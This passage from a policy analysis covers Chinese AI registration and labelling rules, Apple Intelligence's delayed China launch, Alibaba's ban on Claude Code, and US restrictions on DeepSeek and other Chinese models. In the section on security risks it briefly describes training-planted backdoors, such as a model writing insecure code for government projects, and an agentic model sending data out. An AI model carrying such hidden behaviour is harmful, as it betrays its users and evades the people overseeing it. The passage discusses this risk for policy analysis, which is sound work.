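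Companies that generate content must add the labels, but users, social media platforms and app stores also have duties. Users must declare AI-generated content when they post it. Platforms must check uploaded files for the hidden label and tell viewers when they find one. If a file has no hidden label but the user declares that AI made it, or the platform detects signs of AI, the platform must warn viewers that the content may be AI-generated. App stores must ask developers whether their apps generate content, and check their labelling. A provider may leave off the visible label if a user asks for that and accepts responsibility, but it must keep a record for at least six months.

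Companies that generate content probably pay mostly for one-time engineering work. Platforms have a continuing expense because they must check every upload, and detection software both misses AI-generated content and flags content that people made. The large platforms in mainland China are Chinese, so domestic companies probably pay most of the total cost. Enforcement also reaches ordinary publishers. *人工智能月刊* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Merits & Tree, lists a February 2026 crackdown on false information that people had spread without AI labels.

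The labelling rules are a weak trade barrier. They apply regardless of where a model was developed, and a foreign developer can comply without changing how its model answers political questions. Open-weight models again make enforcement difficult, because the company offering the service must do the labelling and someone running a private copy can leave the labels out, but this is equally true of Chinese and American models.

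### Apple's two-year wait

Apple, for example, had to wait for permission to offer AI in China. It introduced the first Apple Intelligence features with iOS 18.1 in 2024, but not in China. Techlicious' *China clears Apple Intelligence for launch on iPhones*, citing Reuters, gives the missing registration as the reason. Apple couldn't use the same models in China as in the United States, so it made an agreement with Alibaba and reportedly another with Baidu.

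The first approval came on 8 July 2026, when Apple's Shanghai subsidiary completed its filing for iPhones, according to Deep News' *Apple's AI Service for China Receives Official Green Light After Two-Year Wait*. The CAC published the decision a week later, together with filings for Samsung, Huawei, Xiaomi, Oppo, Vivo and Nubia. Caixin's *China Clears Mobile AI Models, Paving Way for Apple Intelligence* (2026) reports that the regulator had never cleared models made specifically for smartphones before. Apple's filing number contains what looks like a date, 16 June 2025. If that is when the application began, the filing took nearly thirteen months, far more than the usual two to five.

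Apple then needed a second permission. ChinaTechNews' *Apple Intelligence Coming to China in December With iOS 27.3* (2026) explains that the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which licenses phones for use on Chinese networks, had to add the AI models to those licences. Tim Cook, Apple's executive chairman, announced on 15 October that the service had approval. Developers received a test version on 3 November, according to AppleInsider's *Apple Intelligence arrives in China via iOS 27.3 developer beta* (2026). A headline in Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026) shows that Apple's filing had been extended to iPads and laptops by 9 November. The public launch on iPhones is due in December 2026.

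Apple Intelligence in China will differ from the version sold elsewhere. MacDailyNews' *Apple Intelligence features for China scheduled for December public release* (2026) reports that Alibaba's Qwen replaces OpenAI's ChatGPT for general questions, image analysis and drafting text. Requests go to servers in China instead of Apple's private cloud. Phones made for the mainland market download a content filter, and they keep the Chinese version even when their owners travel abroad. The launch leaves out Apple's image generator and the new AI version of Siri, its voice assistant.

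The rules delayed Apple and left it with a reduced product, although it may have spent some of the two years choosing partners and adapting the features. They also created a business opportunity for Alibaba, since iPhone owners can sign in to Qwen from inside Apple's software. The Mercedes-Benz assistant also uses a Chinese model, supplied by TikTok's owner, ByteDance. Foreign companies can evidently sell products that include AI in China, but the easiest way to get approval is to use a Chinese company's model.

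### The measures against Claude Code

The filing system does not cover what companies use internally, which left a large gap. Many Chinese programmers used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant. AsiaOne's *Alibaba to ban employees from using Anthropic's coding tool, source says* (2026) describes the tool as popular in China even though Anthropic restricts access from there. In July 2026, Chinese companies and officials began to close this gap.

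The trouble started with a Reddit post that said a version of Claude Code could secretly identify Chinese users. Thariq Shihipar of Anthropic said the company began this as an experiment in March, to stop unauthorised resellers and prevent distillation. He said it had since found stronger protections and had been planning to remove the feature, according to ChinaTechNews' *Alibaba Prohibits Employees from Using Anthropic's Claude Code* (2026).

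Alibaba classified Claude Code as high-risk software, banned staff from using it from 10 July, and told them to use its own coding tool, Qoder, instead. Hsiao (2026), in *Alibaba reportedly bans Claude Code for employees, citing security concerns*, adds that employees had to remove Claude models from company computers. The accounts of the ban come from unnamed people, but several outlets had their own sources.

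The government's warning became public a few days after the news of Alibaba's ban. Constantin (2026) reported on 8 July in *China and the US now warn against each other's AI*, citing the American broadcaster CNBC, that Beijing had called Claude Code a security back door. MacCarthy writes that the authorities told users to uninstall Anthropic's models. A state-owned firm in Shandong province has reportedly ordered staff to use domestic tools, and police have reportedly questioned people who resell access to foreign models. If these reports are accurate, the pressure extends well beyond Alibaba's security policy to the resellers on whom most Chinese users of American models depend.

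"Back door" is a strong term for what Anthropic has acknowledged, since it usually means a hidden way into a system, and this feature identified who was using the tool. The concern was still reasonable. A coding assistant can read a company's source code, and this one contained an undisclosed function aimed specifically at Chinese users, which gave companies good reason to wonder whether it contained others.

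### Censorship, security or industrial policy

Censorship explains the filing system best. The Interim Measures put forbidden political content first, and they apply only to services for the public. If the main purpose were to win customers for Chinese developers, the rules would probably cover business use, since companies that write software are among an AI developer's most valuable customers. They would probably also cover it if the main purpose were data security, because programmers are likely to send an American model far more sensitive material than ordinary consumers do.

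Regulators also enforce their AI rules at home. By July 2026 the first phase of a CAC campaign had dealt with more than 14,000 non-compliant AI products, according to Merits & Tree. Few foreign companies offer AI openly in China, so most of these products were probably Chinese.

Under Sykes's definition, a rule that really serves censorship is protectionist if it burdens foreign firms more than censorship requires, not merely because outsiders object to its aim. Apple's filing seems to have taken a long time, which gives some reason to suspect such a burden. But Samsung and five Chinese phone makers appeared on the same list on the same day, which makes it harder to argue that regulators singled out Apple.

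Security is a better explanation for the warning about Claude Code. There was evidence of a specific problem tied to the product's origin. An American company was trying to detect Chinese users, so a warning about its tool makes sense. The security explanation is weaker if a milder measure would have worked. Officials could have warned only against the affected versions or asked for an independent inspection of the software. They may have thought this pointless with a supplier that doesn't want Chinese customers and can change its software at any time.

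Keeping foreign models out benefits Chinese industry. *China's coding tools gain as Claude Code is flagged* (Stan, 2026) names four tools that stand to gain, from ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and Zhipu. *Beyond Claude Code* (Chang, 2026) reports that Chinese technology firms quickly adopted local alternatives. Alibaba has mixed motives for its ban, which protects its source code from a competitor and gives its own product thousands of users. The Interim Measures encourage "independent innovation" in algorithms and chips, and Beijing has discouraged purchases of Nvidia's chips for similar reasons.

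But a rule can benefit domestic companies without having been made for that purpose. The authorities tolerated the use of American models through proxies for years, which a government determined to promote domestic tools is unlikely to have done. They may have changed their minds because Chinese coding tools had become good enough to replace American ones, or because of the hidden feature. Both happened at about the same time, so the timing doesn't show which was the reason. The feature probably prompted the warning, and decent domestic substitutes made it easier to act.

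### How much the Chinese rules exclude on their own

Apple's experience is more informative than the absence of Anthropic and OpenAI from the register, because Apple wanted to sell in China and those two companies refuse Chinese customers anyway. The Chinese rules appear to have delayed Apple by up to two years, and they determined which partner could answer its customers' questions. The effect on American model developers is still uncertain, because although OpenAI lost the place that ChatGPT has on iPhones elsewhere, it would have had to abandon its own policy on China to accept it.

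American open-weight models are another test of how restrictive the registration system is. Their developers can't refuse anyone who downloads the files, so the Chinese rules are the only legal obstacle on either side. Those rules probably don't hinder American models much at present, because the best open-weight models are Chinese and a company in Shanghai has little reason to put an American one through a review. If American open-weight models took the lead, the number of filings based on them would show how restrictive the system is. A developer from a third country that wanted Chinese customers would also be a good test.

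The effect of the 2026 warning is also hard to measure. If fewer Chinese programmers used Claude Code afterward, the cause could be the warning or Anthropic, which already barred Chinese companies before July and was closing loopholes during the same months. People who reach a service through proxies also try not to be counted.

The Chinese rules would matter much more if American companies changed their policy. OpenAI or Anthropic would then need a Chinese subsidiary, a retrained model and several months for the filing, and they would enter a market that already had more than a thousand services. They would also have a duty to report users to the Chinese authorities, which alone might keep them away.

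## US bans on Chinese models in government purchasing

Federal agencies may not use DeepSeek, and neither may their contractors on much of their government work, but people and companies in the United States may use Chinese models privately. The federal bans in force name only DeepSeek and companies connected to it, though proposals in Congress would add other Chinese developers. China's registration rules work almost the other way round, covering AI services for the public and mostly leaving companies free to choose their internal tools.

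### The first bans, on an app

DeepSeek's chatbot became popular worldwide in January 2025, and several American states banned it from government devices within weeks. The executive branch imposed the bans in Texas, New York and Virginia, while legislators in Georgia and Kansas introduced bills that would also have covered other Chinese models, according to Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025).

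The Governor of Virginia's *EO 46* required state employees and contractors to delete DeepSeek's app from government devices by 12 February 2025. It banned them from using any DeepSeek application on equipment the state owned or leased, and banned everyone from using one on the state's wireless networks. Contractors could still use DeepSeek on their own computers and networks. The order covered only applications that DeepSeek had developed, so it apparently didn't apply to an American company's chatbot that ran DeepSeek's weights on American servers.

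Federal agencies at first made their own decisions about Chinese models. The Commerce Department confirmed in 2025 that it had blocked DeepSeek (Johnson, 2026, *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies*).

### The 2026 defence act

Congress passes a National Defense Authorization Act each year to set policy for the military. The act for 2026, which became law in December 2025, gave the Secretary of Defense 30 days to have "covered artificial intelligence" removed from the Pentagon's systems and devices. The act also bars contractors from using such AI to perform Pentagon contracts.

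The definition in *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*, AGORA's copy of the provision, covers any AI from DeepSeek or its parent, the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer, including successors to their current models. It also covers AI from any entity that High-Flyer owns, funds or supports, or in which it has a stake of at least 20 percent. The section does not define "supported by", so a small start-up with a grant from High-Flyer might be covered.

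Other Chinese developers belong to a wider class of "covered artificial intelligence companies", which includes any AI supplier that is based in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or that is on certain US government lists. The act doesn't ban these companies' models, but it requires the Secretary to consider issuing guidance against those that pose a national security risk. Contractors have to stop using a model only if the guidance covers it.

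Several summaries blur this distinction. WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025), a law firm note, describes section 1532 as a ban on AI systems from all four countries. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* describes it in much the same way. A supplier that relied on either summary might drop a Chinese model that the act allows.

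The Secretary can waive the ban case by case for research, security testing, counterterrorism and other military operations, or for critical functions, but must then take steps to reduce the risk. Section 6604 of the act directs the intelligence agencies to remove DeepSeek from their systems, according to Legis1, a site that tracks legislation.

### The Homeland Security order

The ban that the press reported in October 2026 is an order from the Secretary of Homeland Security covering civilian agencies, under a 2018 law on security risks in federal supply chains. That law created the Federal Acquisition Security Council, which reviews suppliers and recommends which ones to exclude. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) can then issue an order for civilian agencies, the Pentagon for defence agencies and the Director of National Intelligence for intelligence agencies (Inside Government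 Contracts, *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act*, 2025). The law isn't specific to China or AI. The first order, in 2025, excluded Acronis, a Swiss cybersecurity company, from intelligence agencies.

The order to remove DeepSeek from US civilian agencies was probably issued three months before it was reported. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) dates the order to 24 July 2026, based on the signed text that DHS published in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, on 20 October. TechSpot's *US bans DeepSeek from federal agencies, prompting angry response from China* also places it in late July, although Johnson dates the Secretary's letter to 26 June.

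The order requires agencies to stop buying from DeepSeek and its affiliates, and to remove those companies' products immediately or ask for an exception. Agencies must also remove other companies' products "developed using DeepSeek implementations". The order does not apply to civilian agencies' national security systems.

An agency has 60 days from the order's issue to request an exception in writing, with a "compelling justification" such as harm to a critical function. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of DHS, decides whether to grant it. The notice doesn't specify which date starts the 60 days. If they run from 24 July, the deadline passed on 22 September, four weeks before the notice was published. If they run from publication, agencies have until 19 December.

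### What Congress is considering

Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill for 2027 names about ten Chinese developers, whereas the 2026 act names only DeepSeek and High-Flyer. The Senate Armed Services Committee sent the bill to the full Senate on 15 June 2026 (Bill Sponsor, *Senate Bill 4784*, 2026). By mid-October the full House had passed its own version, but the Senate's had passed only in committee (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, 2026). The two chambers must agree on one text, and negotiators can drop or rewrite any section.

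The China FIREWALL Act (H.R. 10670) is a separate House bill. Neither it nor the 2027 defence bill appears to have become law by early December 2026. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed by then lapses. When time is short, sponsors often try to add their bill's text to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes.

Two older proposals take other approaches to a ban. The Senate bill S. 765 would require executive agencies to remove a "covered application", which Congress Docket's *A bill to prohibit the use of DeepSeek by the executive agencies* summarises as DeepSeek's application or any successor from High-Flyer or a company it owns. The No Adversarial AI Act, which senators from both parties introduced in June 2025, would instead have the Federal Acquisition Security Council keep a public list of AI from foreign adversaries. The Act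 would restrict agencies' use of anything on the list, according to Akin Gump's *U.S. Lawmakers Introduce No Adversarial AI Act* (2025). Officials could add new developers to such a list without waiting for Congress.

### Applications, developers and derivative models

A ban on an application is the easiest kind to enforce, because an agency can block an app or website by name, but it also covers the fewest ways of using a model. If an American cloud company offers DeepSeek's weights under its own brand, an employee can use the same model without DeepSeek's app or website.

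A ban on a developer covers its models wherever they run, but the drafters have to decide when a modified model stops being that developer's. Section 1532 covers AI "developed by" DeepSeek but doesn't define a derivative model. If an American company trained DeepSeek's weights a little further for legal research, it could argue that it developed the resulting model. The Pentagon could reply that DeepSeek did nearly all the training, so a contractor who uses the product is using DeepSeek's AI. The Pentagon's reading seems better for a lightly modified model, but the company's becomes more plausible as it does more of the training.

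Distillation is harder to classify. In January 2025 DeepSeek published versions of Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen that it had trained on answers from its R1 model. These are DeepSeek's products, so section 1532 probably covers them, although Meta or Alibaba did most of their training. If an American company had trained Llama on the same answers, the resulting model would contain no Chinese weights and DeepSeek would have had no part in making it. It would be a derivative model in the broad sense, but it is doubtful that DeepSeek "developed" it.

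The DHS order's wider language avoids some of these problems but creates others. The phrase "developed using DeepSeek implementations" clearly covers a product that runs on DeepSeek's weights. Read literally, it could also cover a model trained on DeepSeek's answers, or ordinary software whose programmers used DeepSeek to write some of the code. DHS probably did not mean to go that far, since almost no supplier could rule out that its programmers had used DeepSeek this way.

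A workable definition would list the methods it covers, such as further training, merging and compression, and specify whether distillation counts. It would also need a limit, because otherwise a model five steps removed from Qwen would count as Chinese even if little of the original remained. A numerical limit, such as a share of total training computation, would be clearer, but the government would need records from every developer in the chain to check it.

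### An accounting product built on Qwen

Suppose an American company downloads Alibaba's Qwen, trains it further on accounting records and sells the result as bookkeeping software. It runs the model on its own American servers and sends nothing to Alibaba.

The accounting company may sell to the Pentagon unless the Secretary of Defense has issued guidance that covers Qwen. The Secretary has the power to issue such guidance because Alibaba, which develops Qwen, is based in China. The guidance would raise the problem of derivatives again, because the accounting company is American and could claim to have developed its own model.

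Alibaba's apparent place on another list makes the sale riskier. The Pentagon keeps a list of "Chinese military companies" under section 1260H of an earlier defence act. DLA Piper (2026) reported that the Pentagon posted an update in February 2026 and withdrew it within hours without explanation. Alibaba seems to be on the list now, judging by a Department of Defense (2026) procurement memo. The memo carries out a court order of 5 July, in a case Alibaba brought, that temporarily exempts the company from a rule about lobbyists for listed companies. A separate law bars the Pentagon from contracting with listed companies and, from June 2027, from buying their goods and services through other suppliers. It is unclear whether free weights inside another company's software count as Alibaba's goods, which matters to a supplier bidding for a five-year contract.

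The DHS order names only DeepSeek, so it does not stop a civilian agency from buying the product, though the agency can still refuse it on its own judgement. If the company started from one of the Qwen versions that DeepSeek trained, the product would use a DeepSeek model and agencies would have to remove it, even though the file is named "Qwen".

A federal contractor may also buy the product, subject to the same possible guidance. If the product ran on DeepSeek instead, whether the contractor could use it would depend on the task, because Section 1532 bans its use "with respect to the performance of a contract". That probably covers calculating what to bill the Pentagon but not running the payroll of an unrelated division. Most companies keep all their accounts in one system, so this distinction would be hard to apply.

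| Buyer | Product built on Qwen | Same product built on DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | Yes, unless the Secretary issues guidance against it; a further restriction may apply from June 2027 | Probably not, without a waiver |
| Civilian agency | Yes, if the agency is willing | No, without an exception from CISA |
| Defence contractor | Yes, unless the Secretary issues guidance against it | Probably not for work on the contract |
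| Company with no government work | Yes | Yes |

### Proving where a model came from

These rules depend on knowing which model is inside a product. According to the law firm Freshfields, contractors have to investigate where an AI system comes from and who owns its developer. Udinmwen (2026) writes in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* that third-party products are a major difficulty in tracking DeepSeek.

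The simplest evidence of a model's origin is the supplier's own records, which should show what it downloaded and how it trained the model. A federal buyer can ask for a written declaration, and a supplier that knowingly lies to get paid risks heavy damages. This works well when the supplier is honest and knows where the model came from, but less well when it bought the model from another company that had renamed it.

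An inspector who has the weights can check the declaration. An exact copy is easy to recognise, because a short fingerprint computed from the file will match that of the published original. Even slight further training changes the fingerprint completely, so the inspector has to compare the weights themselves. Developers normally start training from random numbers, so two models trained separately end up with unrelated weights. A fine-tuned model's weights usually stay close to the original's, and a strong resemblance across billions of numbers is very unlikely to be a coincidence.

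If the product is a hosted service, outsiders usually can't see the model's weights, so they have to look for clues in the product's technical details or in how the model divides up text and answers unusual questions. These clues can be enough to identify the model confidently, and an outsider discovered that Cursor's Composer 2 was built on Kimi. But a supplier that wants to hide a model's origin can remove many of the clues.

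Proof that a model was derived from a Chinese one is most likely to fail in cases of distillation, because the new model's weights need not resemble the old model's at all. The new model may imitate the old one's style or even give its name, but text written by DeepSeek is now common on the internet, and a developer could have collected some by accident. Merging several models also weakens the resemblance to each. No test can show that a Chinese model played no part in a product's development, so a buyer who demands such a guarantee has to rely on the supplier's word.

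### How the bans reach private buyers

Government rules reach private companies most directly through contractors. According to PilieroMazza's *FASCSA Enforcement Begins*, when an exclusion order under the 2018 law applies to a contract, the contractor may not supply the excluded products or use them to perform the contract, and must check a federal website for new orders while the work continues. Lawyers writing in the National Law Review about the Acronis order complained that contractors had to guess what counts as prohibited "use". A cautious company may therefore ban DeepSeek for all its staff, which is cheaper than tracking who works on which contract.

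Section 1532 covers only work on the Pentagon's contracts. Section 889 of the 2019 defence act, which Freshfields treats as the main precedent, goes further by barring agencies from contracting with a company that uses certain Huawei equipment, even if the company uses it only for private customers.

The bans can also affect private customers who use the same products as the government. In a hypothetical example, a software company saves $1 million a year by using a Chinese model and makes $1.5 million a year in profit from federal customers. If the government bans the model, the company can maintain a separate federal version, replace the model for everyone, or give up its federal customers. A separate version is the cheapest option if it costs $400,000 a year. If it costs $1.2 million, replacing the model for everyone is cheaper, and private customers lose a Chinese model that the law allows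 them to use. If the model saved $2 million a year and a separate version cost $1.8 million, the company would do best to give up its federal customers. The effect on private customers therefore depends on how much of a supplier's business is federal and how easily it can swap models. DoorDash's estimates, from almost no time to six months, suggest that the ease of swapping varies a great deal even within one company.

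There is good evidence that the rules bind contractors, because the duties are in the law and in their contracts, but little so far that the bans change what other companies buy. The Star's *Washington’s DeepSeek ban may deter US firms from adopting Chinese AI models* (2026) reports experts' predictions that the DHS order may influence software firms and cloud providers. Zhang's *China vows to firmly protect firms' rights amid US DeepSeek ban* (2026), in China's state-run Global Times, reports experts' predictions that the order will raise costs for AI users but not curb the spread of Chinese models. The order had been public for less than a week, and neither group had data on its effects.

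Companies' evidence to the House committees suggests a weak effect so far. Airbnb and DoorDash were still using Chinese models in late 2026, more than a year after the first state bans and many months after section 1532. But those bans named DeepSeek, so they gave a company that used Qwen no legal reason to stop. A better test would compare companies with and without federal customers before and after a ban on the models they use. Section 1651 would allow this comparison if it became law.

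### Can a model that sends nothing to China be a security risk?

Most of the reasons in the DHS order concern data. DeepSeek's servers are in China, where the law gives the authorities wide access to private companies' systems. People who open an account give DeepSeek personal information, and their prompts could contain information that Chinese intelligence can act on. DHS also cites research that found critical vulnerabilities in DeepSeek's iPhone app. These are good reasons for a government to ban the app and the hosted service.

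They mostly don't apply to weights on an American server. For that case DHS offers one argument, that the models "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities". Ordinary malware is manageable. Some older file formats for weights can run hidden code when a computer loads them, but newer formats store only the numbers. A backdoor planted in training, such as one that makes the model write insecure code for government projects, is harder to rule out. The danger is greater when the model works as an agent with access to files and the internet, because it could then send data out itself. DHS claims only that such problems are possible, and the next sections cover what testers have found in Chinese models.

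The strongest argument for including local copies is that federal agencies would otherwise have to check, for every product, whether the supplier really runs the model in the United States and has cut it off from its developer. Agencies can buy good American models instead, so a complete ban means spending some more money but losing little capability. A ban is reasonable for an agency that handles tax records or police files, but harder to justify for a researcher who wants to study DeepSeek on an isolated computer. The defence act lists research as a ground for a waiver, but the DHS order does not specifically list it.

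Zhang reports that China's commerce ministry called the order discriminatory and national security a pretext. The order does single out DeepSeek. Johnson points out that some of the privacy concerns also apply to other Chinese models and to American ones, and an agency that has removed DeepSeek may still use Qwen. But this also makes the order a poor protectionist measure, because excluding one Chinese supplier while its Chinese competitors remain eligible would do little to win customers for American developers. A ban on ten Chinese developers would protect American firms much more, but DHS's evidence about DeepSeek's app and servers would not be enough to justify banning the other nine.

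## US proposals to restrict Chinese models in the commercial market

No federal rule stops an ordinary American business from using a Chinese model. Axios reports that the Trump administration worked on four measures against Chinese AI in 2025, but officials who didn't want regulation to stifle innovation blocked them all. The Commerce Department considered adding Chinese AI labs to the Entity List, and it circulated draft rules against Chinese open models under its powers over technology supply chains. The White House considered an executive order that would make hosts responsible for the security of Chinese models. The National Security Agency and a White House cyber office considered issuing a public warning.

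The idea of a ban came back in July 2026 with Moonshot's Kimi K3, a model whose abilities set off a fall in American technology shares, according to Semafor's *US says China's Moonshot stole from Anthropic* (2026). By then some opponents of restrictions, such as the adviser Sriram Krishnan, had left the White House, and officials worried about China had become more vocal. An Axios source expected something "slower and more durable" than a ban, made up of purchasing rules, threats to use the Entity List and public pressure on companies that use Chinese models.

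That forecast has held up fairly well. In August Axios reported that the White House's unpublished framework for checking powerful models before release explicitly did not restrict open models after release. In November the Treasury and the White House science office were discussing a rule that would make companies such as Airbnb disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters report. The rule was meant to discourage use of Chinese models without a restriction that might anger industry or Beijing. It was unclear whether the idea had much support.

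### Supply-chain powers

The Commerce Department's broadest power over Chinese models comes from a 2019 executive order on foreign technology. The order lets the department ban or set conditions on transactions in information technology from companies under the jurisdiction of a foreign adversary, such as China, if the transactions pose an unacceptable security risk. Transactions include installing and using software as well as buying it.

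Commerce used this power in 2024 to bar the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky from selling its software in the United States and from sending updates to existing customers. Customers could keep using the software without penalty, but antivirus software soon becomes useless without updates. An open-weight model doesn't depend on its developer to keep working, so existing copies of Kimi would still work after a similar order against Moonshot.

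A 2025 rule on connected cars bars carmakers from selling cars in the United States that contain certain Chinese or Russian software, starting with model year 2027, and requires them to certify that they comply. A similar rule for AI could stop Anysphere from selling a programming tool built on Kimi, or stop cloud companies from offering Qwen to Airbnb. But the car rule exempts most open-source software, and an AI rule with the same exemption might block very little.

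The Commerce Department could also try to forbid companies to run free copies of Chinese models on their own servers. It would have to show that a foreign person still has an interest in the property. Developers who publish weights under a licence usually claim to own them, and newer Chinese licences strengthen that claim by making large users negotiate separate terms. China's move towards charging for its models may therefore make them easier for the US government to ban.

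Enforcement would still be difficult. Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* suggests that published weights could make an outright ban nearly impossible to enforce. Kyle Chan of Brookings, in a CNBC report quoted by Slashdot, calls it "ultimately impossible" to ban China's open models. A ban would be impossible to enforce against determined individuals but easier to enforce against large companies, which have lawyers, auditors and employees who might report violations. Even if only large companies obeyed, a ban would remove much of the commercial demand for these models. Commerce has not published its 2025 draft.

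### Why an export list might deter use

The Entity List restricts what Americans supply to a listed organisation, not what they obtain from it. Axios therefore overstates the legal effect of listing an AI lab when it describes this as effectively cutting off American access to the lab's models without a licence. A listing could still discourage companies from using those models.

Companies that build products on a model often want to work with its developer. If Moonshot were listed, a company that sent it unpublished code or technical details of a fault might be exporting technology that requires a licence. The company's lawyers might decide that it is safer to have no contact at all. Moonshot would also lose legal access to American chips and software, so customers might doubt that it could keep improving its models.

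A listing is also a public warning that the US government thinks an organisation is acting against American security or foreign policy interests. Banks, insurers and large customers check their business partners against such lists. A start-up may not want to explain to an investor why its product depends on a listed company, and it may also expect tougher measures to follow.

Zhipu has been on the US Entity List since January 2025 but still released a very capable open-weight model in 2026. It is harder to tell whether the listing deterred American users, because the published adoption figures cover Chinese models as a group. Comparing American use of Zhipu's models with use of similar ones from unlisted developers, such as Moonshot, would help answer that question.

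Stan (2026), in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*, reported in June that a government panel had agreed to add DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the blacklist. The administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. This suggests that it treats the blacklist partly as a bargaining tool, so a company can't assume that officials consider an unlisted developer safe.

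### Emergency powers and sanctions

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the president declare an emergency over a foreign threat and then block property and transactions in which foreigners have an interest. The 2019 order on technology is based on this act. The president could also use the act more directly, by having the Treasury sanction a Chinese developer.

Sanctions would go much further than the Entity List. If the Treasury fully sanctioned Moonshot, Americans could not pay the company, sign a licence with it or use its hosted service without permission. The effect on companies that have no contract with a developer is less clear. Airbnb uses Qwen without paying Alibaba, so the effect of sanctions on Alibaba would depend on whether a free copy of Qwen still counts as Alibaba's property.

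In a related case, a federal appeals court ruled in 2024 that the Treasury could not block certain self-running cryptocurrency programs because nobody could own or control them. The government would have a better argument about Qwen, since Alibaba made it and licenses it. Users would probably invoke the 1977 act's exception for informational materials. But many companies would stop using the model long before a court ruled, because the Treasury can fine businesses for violating sanctions even if the violation was accidental.

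In July, after the White House accused Moonshot of copying an American model, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned that "open source is not open season on American IP", according to CTech. He said sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table" for companies whose copying amounted to theft.

In October the US government sanctioned five Chinese entities for stealing AI secrets, but not for copying models. The entities had links to Linwei Ding, whom a jury had convicted of stealing confidential technology from Google, according to Prokerala's *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft* (2026). One was Ding's start-up, and the others included investment funds connected to the Beijing incubator that financed it.

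The law behind these sanctions could be a model for action against developers. It covers thefts of American trade secrets that threaten national security or the economy, as Foley & Lardner's *What Every Multinational Should Know About… The First Use of Economic Sanctions* explains. The sanctions on one of the funds forbid all transactions with it except importing goods, according to the terms reproduced in Mr. Sanctions' *October 19, 2026* (2026). A download probably doesn't count as importing goods, so the exception might not cover American users of a sanctioned developer's model. The government would first have to show that the developer had stolen a trade secret, which is easy to argue for files taken from Google's network but harder for answers that a company sells to its customers.

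### A duty on hosts

In 2025, the White House considered an executive order that would have allowed American companies to host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach. The order would not have prohibited any model, but a strict version would have worked much like a ban, even without the liability, because no competent engineer can guarantee that a large model contains no hidden behaviour.

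The order would have avoided the problem of regulating a foreign developer, because American hosts have assets that courts can reach. Its effect on users would have depended on where they run their models. Airbnb told Reuters that it runs Chinese models only through approved American service providers, so it would have lost access to the models if those providers stopped offering them. The news and information company Thomson Reuters runs a heavily retrained version of Qwen on its own infrastructure, so a rule covering only companies that host models for others might not have affected it.

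War on the Rocks warns that each new compliance requirement may drive developers to less regulated alternatives, including services hosted in China with no screening. Using those services would be worse for data security than using an American host that runs the same weights. The government could reduce this risk by also restricting services hosted in China, or by asking less of American hosts. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, recommends the second approach. It wants the Commerce Department to publish good practice for security tests by cloud companies that run models from untrusted developers.

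The White House never issued the order. Axios wrote in August that such tools remained available, but no new version has become public.

### The House committees' investigation

The most detailed official case against Chinese models is the joint report of 20 November 2026 by the House Homeland Security Committee and the House's select committee on China. The committees' Republican chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, opened the investigation in April with letters to Airbnb and Anysphere, and later added DoorDash. They collected documents, written answers and internal evaluations from the three companies. They also received classified briefings, consulted American AI developers and security executives, and met privately with agencies, industry and academics.

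Bot Mutiny notes that the committees call the three companies "illustrative, not exhaustive" and do not appear to accuse them of breaking any law. The committees chose at least Airbnb and Anysphere because both were already known to use Chinese models, so the companies are good evidence of how businesses use these models but not of how many do.

The committees' first finding is that Chinese open-weight models are already widely used in the American economy and that much of this use is hard to track. Airbnb uses customised versions of Qwen in a support assistant that handles about 80,000 interactions a day, and another model to summarise about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash had approved 25 families of Chinese models and put them to "non-trivial" use. The committees also report that Chinese models made up 41 percent of downloads from the leading open-model website over the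 previous year.

These figures show that Chinese models are common, but not that American business depends on them. Download counts include experiments, repeated copies and downloads from outside the United States. DoorDash counted a use as non-trivial if it cost at least $5,000 in computing and serving, so 25 families could represent as little as $125,000 of spending. Airbnb says its AI work runs "overwhelmingly on US-origin models". AsiaOne reported that the three most used models in October on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were Chinese, but OpenRouter's customers may be unusually willing to switch for a lower price.

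The second finding is that companies adopt Chinese models because they are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best American ones, and that the United States has no competitive open-weight alternative. A ban would therefore force companies to switch to a model that costs more or performs worse. This is also why the committees put so much emphasis on building American open models. The third finding is that much of China's progress rests on capabilities taken from American models, which is the subject of the distillation dispute.

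The fourth finding is that Beijing uses open weights to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology, and that Chinese developers have begun to charge for it. The chairmen cite a State Council instruction to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and researchers at a state academy who described a plan to combine cheap exports with features that make the technology hard to switch away from. Leading developers are losing a lot of money and receive state funds and subsidised computing. The evidence for state support is stronger than the evidence for dependence, since American technology companies also sell at a loss to win customers.

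The chairmen compare Chinese models to equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which American carriers kept buying after Congress warned about it in 2012, and which Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace. The chairmen argue that AI models are even harder to remove, because companies modify them, rename them and build them into other products. This is a good argument for keeping records of where models come from. The comparison is weaker on replacement time, because DoorDash's estimates suggest it could replace most of its Chinese models far faster than a carrier could replace its radio towers.

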